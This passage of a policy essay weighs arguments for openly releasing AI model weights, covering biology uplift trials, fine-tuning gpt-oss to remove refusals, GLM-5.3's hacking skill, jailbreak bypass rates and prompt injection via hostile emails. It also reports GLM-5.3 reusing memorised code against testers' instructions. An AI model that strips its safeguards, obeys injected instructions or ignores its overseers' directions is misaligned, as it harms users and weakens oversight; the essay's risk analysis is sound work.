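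Kapoor and colleagues assessed two harms and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it already considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Image editors had long made such pictures possible, but someone can fine-tune an open model on a particular person and share it for anyone with a laptop to use, which a search engine doesn't allow. So the argument had failed for at least one kind of harm by early 2024.

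They also acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the risk of a release against its benefits, covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of, and excludes AI takeover, which they call speculative.

Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that developers often don't say whom they imagine as the attacker. A model that adds nothing for a trained virologist may add a good deal for a beginner. It may also help only the virologist, if the beginner can't tell good advice from bad.

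### Trials with novices

The obvious way to measure uplift is to give some people a model and others only the internet, set them the same task and compare the results. In 2024 the research institute RAND did this with 15 teams, whose task was to plan a biological attack. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, according to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Kapoor and colleagues report that an OpenAI study from the same year also found that a model gave no significant advantage over the internet in getting the necessary information.

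Both results are now mainly of historical interest. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, and with 15 teams only a very large effect would have been detectable. By 2025, however, Anthropic's own trials, with about ten people each, showed a large enough gain in planning to acquire a biological weapon that Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its closed model Claude Opus 4.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience in the summer of 2025 and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Both groups worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, without human help, on tasks that together model the production of a virus from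 its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Experts and professional forecasters had predicted 27 percent and 12 percent.

This trial is the best single piece of evidence for the argument, but it is weaker than it looks because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The people with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and more of them got past 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 may therefore have slightly reduced people's chance of success or more than doubled it,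 but they probably didn't multiply it by five.

Hong and colleagues also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build. Most participants still failed, which supports the claim that information isn't the main obstacle. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

The results are very different for tasks done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly, and their accuracy was just over 17 percent, compared with about 5 percent for those without. On three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models often scored higher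 working alone than the novices did using them.

Models made no clear difference on one of the eight tests, in which the researchers gave every participant the scientific paper behind the problem. The group without models scored 58 percent and the group with them scored 53. The information was already public, as the argument holds, but the result suggests that novices lack the ability to find the right paper among millions and recognize it, which a model can supply. This is weak evidence because the instructions contained an error.

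A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the laboratory result with the computer result and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The usual explanation is "tacit knowledge", the skill people gain by doing something rather than reading about it. If that is the real barrier, it should remain largely in place as models improve, since a model can't give anyone manual skill.

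Two pieces from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, cast doubt on this. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations with the models in the 2025 trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Poor manual skill was therefore not the only reason participants failed, and the models' advice had become more accurate by 2026. Because the 2025 result applies to that year's models, it would be a mistake to rely on it for a release today. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

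### Developers' own trials

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger planning exercise to test an unreleased Amazon model. About 140 of the 527 participants worked on biology. They had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Some planned with a search engine, some with the model, and some with a search engine on the first day and the model on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group each came from.

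They found no material uplift in biology, but did find it for radiological weapons. They counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. So a model that helped a great deal with first drafts but little with revision would not count as giving material uplift.

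Amazon responded to the radiological result by retraining the model and updating its content filter, and the new version stayed below the threshold. Anyone who had downloaded the original weights would still be able to run them without the retraining or the filter.

The smallest recent trial tested Reflection AI's new open model, Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the K3 users scored zero. The K3 users averaged 6.6 and the Beam users 0.4, but one K3 user's score of 56 accounts for most of that difference. Without that person, the K3 average would be about 1.1.

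Reflection AI admits that the difference isn't statistically significant, then concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't establish that, because no participant worked with only a search engine. At most, it suggests that Beam is no more dangerous than K3. An average is also a poor guide to misuse, because one user who succeeds matters more than nine who fail.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

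None of these trials covers a skilled attacker who retrains the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this case, run on gpt-oss before OpenAI published the model in August 2025. The test assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

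OpenAI's researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with dangerous requests by rewarding it whenever it did. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model's general ability didn't suffer. They then trained it further on biology, with a web browser and data that experts helped build, and made a separate version for cyberattacks.

They compared the biology version of gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models that people could already download. The o3 they used had its refusals removed, to stand in for what an attacker might get out of a closed model with jailbreaks. gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. It usually scored higher than any of the open models, but not by much. It beat DeepSeek's R1 by about 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests.

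OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that an attacker could not fine-tune the model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger, and that publishing it would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had been below the High level, so a model that did no better probably was too.

This is a much better test than checking whether the published version refuses bad requests, since an attacker won't use that version. The result is still an estimate. The researchers could not retrain the rival open models in the same way, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. But they may also have understated it, because their training data was small, their tools were simple, and most of their biology tests used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work.

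### Search engine, closed model or another open model

These studies can seem to contradict each other, partly because the researchers used different baselines. RAND, Amazon, Hong and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues compared models with the internet. OpenAI used a closed model and other open models, and Reflection AI used another open model. The choice of baseline can change the answer even if everybody agrees about the model itself.

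Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people attempt some harmful task. With a search engine, 2 percent succeed. With the best existing open model, 7 percent succeed. With a new open model stripped of its safeguards, 8 percent would. A closed model would give 10 percent among people who got past its safeguards, and those who didn't would have to use whatever else they have.

| What people have before the release | Success before | Success after | Extra successes |
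|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 2% | 8% | 60 |
| A search engine, and a closed model that stops 70% of them | 4.4% | 8.6% | 42 |
| A search engine, and a closed model that stops 10% of them | 9.2% | 9.8% | 6 |
| A search engine, and the existing open model | 7% | 8% | 10 |

In the second row, for example, 30 percent of people get past the safeguards and succeed at the 10 percent rate. The other 70 percent use search and succeed at the 2 percent rate, so the overall rate is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 percent. After the release, those 70 percent use the open model instead and succeed at the 8 percent rate, which raises the overall rate to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6 percent. Releasing the same weights adds 60 successes in the first row and 6 in the third.

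On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored about 10 percent with the internet and 41 percent with mid-2025 models. Reflection AI reports that Beam, working alone, scored 61 percent on a later version of the test, the highest of 13 open models but only 0.3 points above the next. The two versions may differ in difficulty, and a model that answers questions well won't necessarily help its user do equally well. Even so, Beam looks like a large advance over a novice with a search engine, but almost none over the best open model people already had.

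The right baseline for deciding whether to publish a particular model is whatever an attacker would otherwise use, normally the best tool available. By late 2026 that was no longer a search engine, so the original version of the argument, which used search engines as the baseline, is the least relevant today. The version that compares a model with other open models is much stronger, but only because other developers have already published those models.

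The comparison with closed models depends on how well their safeguards work. If the safeguards stop almost no one, publishing the weights of a similar model changes little. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 percent of the people with models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. The researchers inferred this figure largely from what people happened to write about the experience, so it is less certain than it sounds. But it supports Kapoor and colleagues' warning against assuming that a closed release is safe.

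This also means an open model's marginal risk can rise even if the model doesn't change. If closed companies' safeguards improve from stopping 10 percent of attackers to stopping 70 percent, the release in the table adds 42 successes instead of 6.

### Many small steps

Comparing each new open model with existing ones can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose each new model makes some attack 15 percent more likely to succeed than the previous one. None of the trials described above could reliably detect so small a difference, and every developer could truthfully say that its release adds little. After ten releases, the attack would be about four times as likely to succeed (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.05), although nobody had decided to allow an increase that large.

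Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warn that a series of open releases could reach a high level of danger even if no single one is a clear step up. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the practice of judging an open release only against earlier ones as "bad risk management policy", partly because nobody can recall published weights, so a baseline of open models can go up but not down.

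The steps can also be large, since one developer can publish a model far more dangerous than any before it, and that model then becomes the baseline for everyone else. K3 alarmed Washington in July 2026, and by November Reflection AI was using it as the standard to show that Beam was safe to publish. Reflection AI rates Beam's risk as "Limited", which it defines partly by comparison with similar open models. By that part of the definition, a dangerous model can get a good rating if similar open models exist.

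The best reply is that the objection is right about the total, but the latest developer can do nothing useful about it. If thousands of people have already downloaded a model that can help with an attack, withholding a second one of equal ability prevents no attacks. It only deprives honest users of the new model's advantages, such as lower running costs. If anyone is responsible for the fourfold increase, it is the developers who took each step, and by the eleventh release it is too late to undo the first ten.

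The total can also grow more slowly than the models improve. Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to reassess society's defences as well as the model. If companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders better every year, a more capable attacker may be no more likely to succeed. That is a reason for hope, but nobody has to strengthen the defences before the next release.

As a practical remedy, the 2025 safety report suggests setting a tolerable level of risk before asking how much a release adds. OpenAI's two questions about gpt-oss roughly follow this approach. One compares the model with other open models, which is a relative standard, but the other uses the High level, which is meant to be a fixed limit. A developer who respects both can't exceed that limit through a series of small steps.

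I think this works for a single careful developer, but not for all of them together.

A ceiling works only until somebody publishes a model above it. The next developer with an equally dangerous model can then correctly argue that withholding it would achieve nothing. So a ceiling has to bind whoever would be first to cross it, in any country, and both Amodei and Lambert doubt that anything short of a global agreement could do that.

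The total help from models seems to have grown when measured from a fixed starting point. The trials of 2024 found no significant gain over the internet. By mid-2025 models were giving novices a large advantage on computer-based tasks and perhaps a modest one in the laboratory, and their advice has improved since. The most important open question in this part of the debate is how much of this carries over to physical work with the models of late 2026. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

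### What the argument does for each hazard

When the argument is true, it directly answers the concern about misuse. It is probably true of most individual open releases that only match models people can already download. It was false for fake sexual images in 2024, and it would be false for the first open model that is much more capable in biology than the others.

The argument that an open model adds little to what people can already get doesn't answer the fear of acceleration. A rival company downloads K3 to see what Moonshot built and how well it works, not to learn what it could have found on Google. The equivalent argument about acceleration would be that rivals already know whatever the release reveals, and a trial with novices can't test that. A model that gives would-be attackers no help could still bring the next, more powerful model forward by months.

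## Does wide release help defenders more than attackers?

The signatories of the July letter argued that attackers already use AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Defenders also need to use those models freely. A closed model may refuse to examine malware, as Hugging Face found. It may also cost more than a volunteer programmer can pay, or require a firm to send its private code to another company. An open model avoids these problems. When a defender fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the software is safer, whereas an attacker can exploit a flaw only until somebody notices it.

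In August 2026, Z.ai argued for openness in the case of GLM-5.3, an open model it had trained to find security flaws. It wrote on X that a world with open "attack surfaces" also needs "an open shield", according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But attackers can download the model too, so the argument works only if the release helps defenders more than attackers.

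### What decides who benefits more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. It covers AI research in general, including papers, code and weights, but only deliberate misuse. Most of its framework can be summarised as five questions.

| Question | Publication favours attackers if | Publication favours defenders if |
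|---|---|---|
| Who would have had the knowledge anyway? | Defenders would, attackers would not | Attackers would, defenders would not |
| What else does an attacker need? | Very little | Scarce skills or a lot of money |
| How many more people will work on a defence? | Few | Many |
| Does a good defence exist? | No, the weakness is basic to the system | Yes, a small change removes the weakness |
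| How does the defence reach people? | Every owner has to change something costly | One company can update everybody |

Publishing a model's weights makes the most difference to people who have the skill to use them but could not afford to train the model themselves. Many criminal gangs could not afford the training, and neither could most of the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to choose the policy they would like their whole field to follow. A developer who accepted this rule could not defend a release by saying that it adds little to the previous one.

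For software flaws, the answers to most of the five questions favor publication. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and the software's maker can send it to users over the internet. Attackers might well find the flaw themselves, so secrecy offers little protection. Security researchers therefore usually publish the flaws they discover, after giving the maker time to fix them.

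In other fields the same policy can be a mistake. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, one building at a time, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is an even clearer case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

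AI researchers borrowed the software argument anyway. When OpenAI held back the largest versions of its model GPT-2 in 2019, two students at Brown University built and published a copy to show that withholding the model was pointless. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that security researchers often wait before disclosing a flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe argued in reply that much AI misuse exploits human habits, not code. Criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases.

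This criticism seems not to apply to GLM-5.3, because its most worrying skill concerns software. But a researcher who discovers one software flaw can warn the maker and wait for the patch before publishing it. When a developer publishes a model that finds flaws, everybody can start looking at once, and nobody can have warned the makers about flaws that haven't been found yet.

### The case of GLM-5.3

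Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. It started from GLM-5.2, which it had published in June, and had the model practise security tasks in simulated environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model also became much better at exploiting flaws, which Z.ai had not intended.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while its security partners tried the model and the company strengthened the safeguards. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese company had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release.

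Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests that such cheap scanning could be "a gift" to companies. Both efforts help defenders, but Z.ai could have found the same flaws and run the same service without publishing the weights.

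Two outside assessments followed in September. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, published its results on the 17th. Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on the 29th. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares the two sets of numbers, which appear below with Z.ai's own.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
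|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | CyberGym: trigger known flaws in source code | 84.5% | Claude Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench: partial credit | 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench: partial credit, best of three attempts | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench: complete exploits only | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
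| Anthropic | Taking control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 6% |

ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. An attack can succeed partly, for instance by crashing the program without taking it over, so the score depends heavily on whether the tester gives partial credit.

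Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up and CAISI concluded that it was clearly behind, but they compared it with different models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which dates from April. CAISI used the best American models available and put GLM-5.3 about four months behind them, or around April, counting back from August. Both findings therefore put GLM-5.3 roughly level with the best closed model from the spring. The difference between 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts is also small enough to be chance.

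All three testers have an interest in the result. Anthropic sells closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to lead. Z.ai sells access to its models, and KrASIA reported that its shares had risen by more than 2,000 percent between its January listing and late June. Since Z.ai and Anthropic both had reasons to describe the model as powerful, CAISI's more reserved result is a useful check on theirs. OpenAI signed the July letter that called wide access good for defenders, but on 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with skills like these would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

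Fasano and colleagues call GLM-5.3's safeguards "lax". In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed them 64 to 100 percent of the time, but the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. People had posted modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release. The safeguards Z.ai strengthened during the two-week delay were therefore of little lasting use, and the partners' early access was probably worth more.

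Fasano and colleagues grant in a single sentence that GLM-5.3's abilities can also benefit defenders, but they don't try to say whether defenders or attackers benefit more. One of their experiments illustrates how hard that is. A researcher set the model to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker, but a criminal could have done the same work and kept them secret.

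CAISI's testing is somewhat encouraging for defenders. A security team often has to let a model read hostile emails and documents, which may contain hidden instructions meant to hijack it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly known attacks of this kind succeeded against GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, but that it resisted attacks CAISI had specially developed less well than American models did.

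GLM-5.3 also did relatively better at triggering flaws than at turning them into working attacks, and defenders mostly need the first skill. This would give defenders an advantage if the skill carried over to finding new flaws, but CyberGym mostly tests known ones. *GLM-5.3* (2026), by noze, cites a warning from the test's creators, whose runs produced 759 crashes. People checked these by hand and confirmed only 9 as previously unknown flaws. A defender has to sort through all such reports and fix every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one that works.

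The security company Irregular found another reason for caution. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks and completed 3 at least once, the best result the company had seen from an open model. In separate tests on finding flaws in open-source programs, code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A firm checking its private code can't count on that help. The model also kept reproducing remembered code after testers told it not to, which matters to anyone who plans to let it act freely on their own network.

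### Four to seven months of warning

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones on cyberattacks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test.

One test had 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for someone with a technical background but little security experience to problems for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, which gives the figure of 4 months.

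The other was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack required 32 steps and would have taken a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier.

AISI regards the 7-month figure as the weaker of the two. It has only a few such networks, and it can't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or just lost track of a long task. The networks also have no staff watching for intruders, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-defended company. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

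The largest uncertainty was whether open models would repeat the jumps in hacking ability made by two closed models from April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those jumps were some of the biggest AISI had ever seen, and it said its figures could not predict whether open models would match them. American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took this as a sign that the alarm might be exaggerated. The signs stayed reassuring for a few weeks, until Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark and counted 50 complete exploits.

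Later estimates of the gap are close to AISI's. CAISI estimates about four months for GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer estimate for the same model, based on an index built by the research group Epoch AI.

The gap matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. If the best closed model can find a flaw today, an open model will probably be able to find it in four to seven months. Defenders who have the closed model can find the flaw first, but then somebody has to write a patch and the owners of the affected machines have to install it.

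The value of the gap depends mainly on how fast they do that. Suppose a patch is ready on the first day and half of the machines still unpatched receive it every *h* months. After *t* months, the share still open to attack is 2^(−*t*/*h*). The values of *h* below are invented.

| Half of the remaining machines get the patch every | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
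|---|---|---|
| 1 month (a browser that updates itself) | 6% | 1% |
| 3 months (a carefully run office network) | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months (old hospital or factory equipment) | 79% | 67% |

The gap is long enough for a browser but achieves little for old equipment, where an extra three months hardly helps. These figures are optimistic because defenders will find some flaws only near the end of the gap. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected the rise in attacks over the following months to come from known but unpatched flaws.

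Defenders have this time only because the strongest models are closed at first. If a company openly released the most capable model in the world, attackers and defenders would start searching on the same day. The argument that open models help defenders is therefore much stronger when the open model arrives several months after an equally good closed one, which Lambert also considers the safest arrangement.

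### Project Glasswing, or defence without publication

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, instead of putting it on general sale, gave chosen defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. These defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, so the defenders had a head start of nearly five months.

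This is the best evidence that defenders can benefit from a very capable model without anyone publishing it. The figure of 10,000 comes from Anthropic and counts flaws found, not flaws fixed. It may not be comparable with Z.ai's 2,400, since the two companies may count differently. Still, it is hard for a developer to claim that publication is the only way to equip defenders.

A better objection is that vetted access reaches too few people. The company decides who counts as a defender, and it is more likely to think of a large bank than someone who maintains a small but widely used program at weekends. Defenders in countries on bad terms with the United States may get no access. Vetting also takes time, and Hugging Face needed help while investigating a break-in. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made its security model GPT-5.5-Cyber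 more permissive in June. Closed American models still refused to help Hugging Face a month later. And vetting fails if outsiders get access anyway, as the Discord group did with Mythos.

Most of these problems can be remedied without publishing weights. A company could approve more people, approve them before an emergency, and run scans for maintainers who can't pay. But it could not easily serve a firm that refuses to send its code to anyone, or a government that doesn't trust American companies, so an open model is better for them.

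A developer can also combine the two approaches, as Z.ai did when it gave partners early access before the public release. The weakness was that the delay lasted only two weeks. Security researchers often give the maker of a single faulty program longer than that, and Z.ai's partners had to prepare for a tool that could find flaws in almost any program.

Such delays are useful even if every attacker will eventually have a dangerous model, because they lengthen the period before that happens, when better security does the most good. Some people disagree with all such delays. A column in Lawfare calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on tightening security. That is good advice whether or not the models can be kept from attackers.

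### Biology has no quick patch

The argument is much weaker for biological attacks. Someone who learns how a program can be broken has usually learned most of what they need to repair it, but they can learn how to make a virus without learning how to stop it. Stopping a virus takes a vaccine or a drug, which researchers have to discover, test on people and manufacture, and which health services then have to deliver to one person at a time. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that nobody has managed the first step for some viruses, such as HIV. Amodei made the same comparison in July when he disputed that open models favour defenders.

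A lead of four to seven months is therefore far less useful when there is no vaccine for a health service to distribute, though it may be enough to patch a browser.

Some biological defences can be updated quickly, like software. If the companies that sell synthetic DNA learn of a new way to get a dangerous order past their screening, they can change the screening at once for all their customers. But there are few enough of these companies that a developer could give them all vetted access to a model, so they would gain little extra from its wide release.

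A developer can't easily release a model's software skills without also releasing its biology skills. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the finding is not evidence of the model's skill in biology. Removing dangerous biology from the training data might separate the two sets of skills, within the limits that Casper and colleagues describe. Unless that works, the benefit of a release to software defenders has to outweigh the biological risk as well.

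### Little help for attackers, much help for defenders?

People who favour open release often say both that a new model adds little to what attackers already have and that defenders badly need it. These claims are in tension, because finding a flaw takes the same work whoever does it. If attackers gain little from GLM-5.3 because they could already get something nearly as good, then presumably defenders could too. Axios reported in June that researchers could already find, without models like Mythos, many of the flaws those models were finding. That gives us equal reason to worry less about attackers and to expect less benefit for defenders.

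Both claims can be true if attackers had better access than defenders before the release and everyone can use the model once its weights are public.

| Before the release | Attackers with a model this good | Defenders with a model this good | Attackers who gain one | Defenders who gain one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models are easy to trick, and often refuse honest requests | 80% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
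| Closed models are hard to trick, and vetted defenders get full access | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

In the first row, the safeguards block a larger share of defenders than of attackers, because criminals lie to the model or steal an account while honest users accept its refusal. Publishing the weights then helps three times as large a share of defenders as of attackers, and both claims are true. In the second row, both are false. The two claims are therefore true or false together, depending on how well companies with closed models tell attackers from defenders.

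What happened to Hugging Face fits the first row, as does the 2025 study in which about nine in ten novices reported no trouble with safeguards. Glasswing and the failure of Anthropic's simulated attacks against its own Claude models fit the second, though Anthropic is the source for both. If companies with closed models move towards the second row, the case for giving defenders open weights will weaken even if open models keep improving.

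The two claims might also both be true if attackers already know of more flaws than they can use because something else limits them. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, doubts that this is very reassuring. Saxe thinks no single task limits most of the criminal economy, but a private AI agent could help gangs with many tasks at once, from breaking into a network to spreading through it. An open model's privacy attracts gangs as well as hospitals, since no company watches how they use it. Axios reported in August that somebody had already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

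Low prices also help both sides. In AISI's tests, one attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the lowest of these prices, a volunteer could afford to scan a program every night, and a criminal could afford to try thousands of targets.

### What the argument does for each hazard

Publishing a capable model helps attackers misuse it. The benefit to defenders can at best offset this, by reducing the share of attacks that get past their defences. If a release doubles the number of working attacks, harm falls only if defenders more than halve that share. They might manage this for software that updates itself, especially if they have had several months with an equally good closed model. They are much less likely to manage it for equipment that nobody patches, and there is little reason to expect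 it in biology. Nobody has yet measured both effects for a real release, so claims that open models favour either defenders or attackers overall are guesses.

The argument does not answer the fear of acceleration. Patching a browser doesn't stop a rival company from studying GLM-5.3 and building a stronger model. Patches might hinder an AI that acts on its own, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, but they would not give anyone more time to prepare for the next model. If defenders must always have open models as good as the attackers' best tools, developers will have to keep publishing stronger ones, which people who fear acceleration want them to stop doing.

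## Does open release bring more powerful AI sooner?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) split the fear of acceleration into two questions: whether openness speeds up AI development and, if it does, whether faster development is desirable.

He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as possible. He did not discuss the weights of large language models, which were not yet a topic of debate in 2016, and some of his reasoning does not apply well to them.

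### Shared ideas and lost profits

In the short run, openness spreads existing techniques, because ideas and software cost almost nothing to copy. Bostrom expected this effect to be positive but small, since so much AI research was already public.

Over a period long enough for new research, openness can both speed up and slow down progress. Labs that share their work avoid repeating each other's, and nobody has to negotiate over patents. But a company that can't keep an idea to itself earns less from it and may spend less on finding the next one. It would still have some reasons to invest. Doing its own research makes it better at using other people's and gives it a head start while rivals copy. It may also sell something that the free idea makes more valuable, such as technical support, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish.

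Bostrom thought that if a law or a strong custom pushed every lab to open up, AI progress could either speed up or slow down overall. He was more confident about a single lab choosing openness by itself, which would plausibly speed up progress, especially if the lab shared theory or better ways of working. Its rivals would keep their secrets and most of their profits, so they would go on investing, and everyone would gain the shared ideas.

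Bostrom was less sure about the effect of releasing a finished product that competes directly with commercial ones. He cites an economic model by Saint-Paul in which, under some assumptions, free inventions drive out so much commercial research that growth slows. An open-weight model such as K3 is such a product, so Bostrom's guess that openness speeds up AI applies better to a published training method than to a published model.

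### Is sooner worse?

Bostrom thought faster progress was good in the near term, for reasons such as economic growth and fewer road deaths. His main long-term worry was that it would leave people less time to learn how to control very advanced AI. He argued that safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway, so a general move to openness would speed up the rest of the field more than it sped up safety research.

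There are also long-term reasons to hurry. Superintelligent AI might prevent other catastrophes, such as nuclear war. It might also greatly extend people's lives, and almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year it is delayed.

A rough calculation shows how much that last reason can justify. It assumes, generously, that superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived, and that a catastrophe would kill everybody. About 0.08 percent of the population would then die during a month's delay (1 percent a year divided by 12). Delay saves lives overall if the extra month of preparation cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.08 percentage points. If it cuts the risk by half a point, delay saves about six times as many lives as it loses, counting only people alive today. If safety researchers can achieve almost nothing in a month, hurrying saves more lives. Anyone who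 also counts future generations has a stronger reason to wait.

The record of open-source software doesn't settle the matter. People admire it partly because it sped up technology for decades, but one AI safety researcher pointed out in an online discussion that this speed-up is also the reason to worry about it now.

Bostrom expected a little more openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of AI development. He worried more that it would narrow the gap between the leading developers, so that any of them that paused would risk falling behind.

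### Methods and weights

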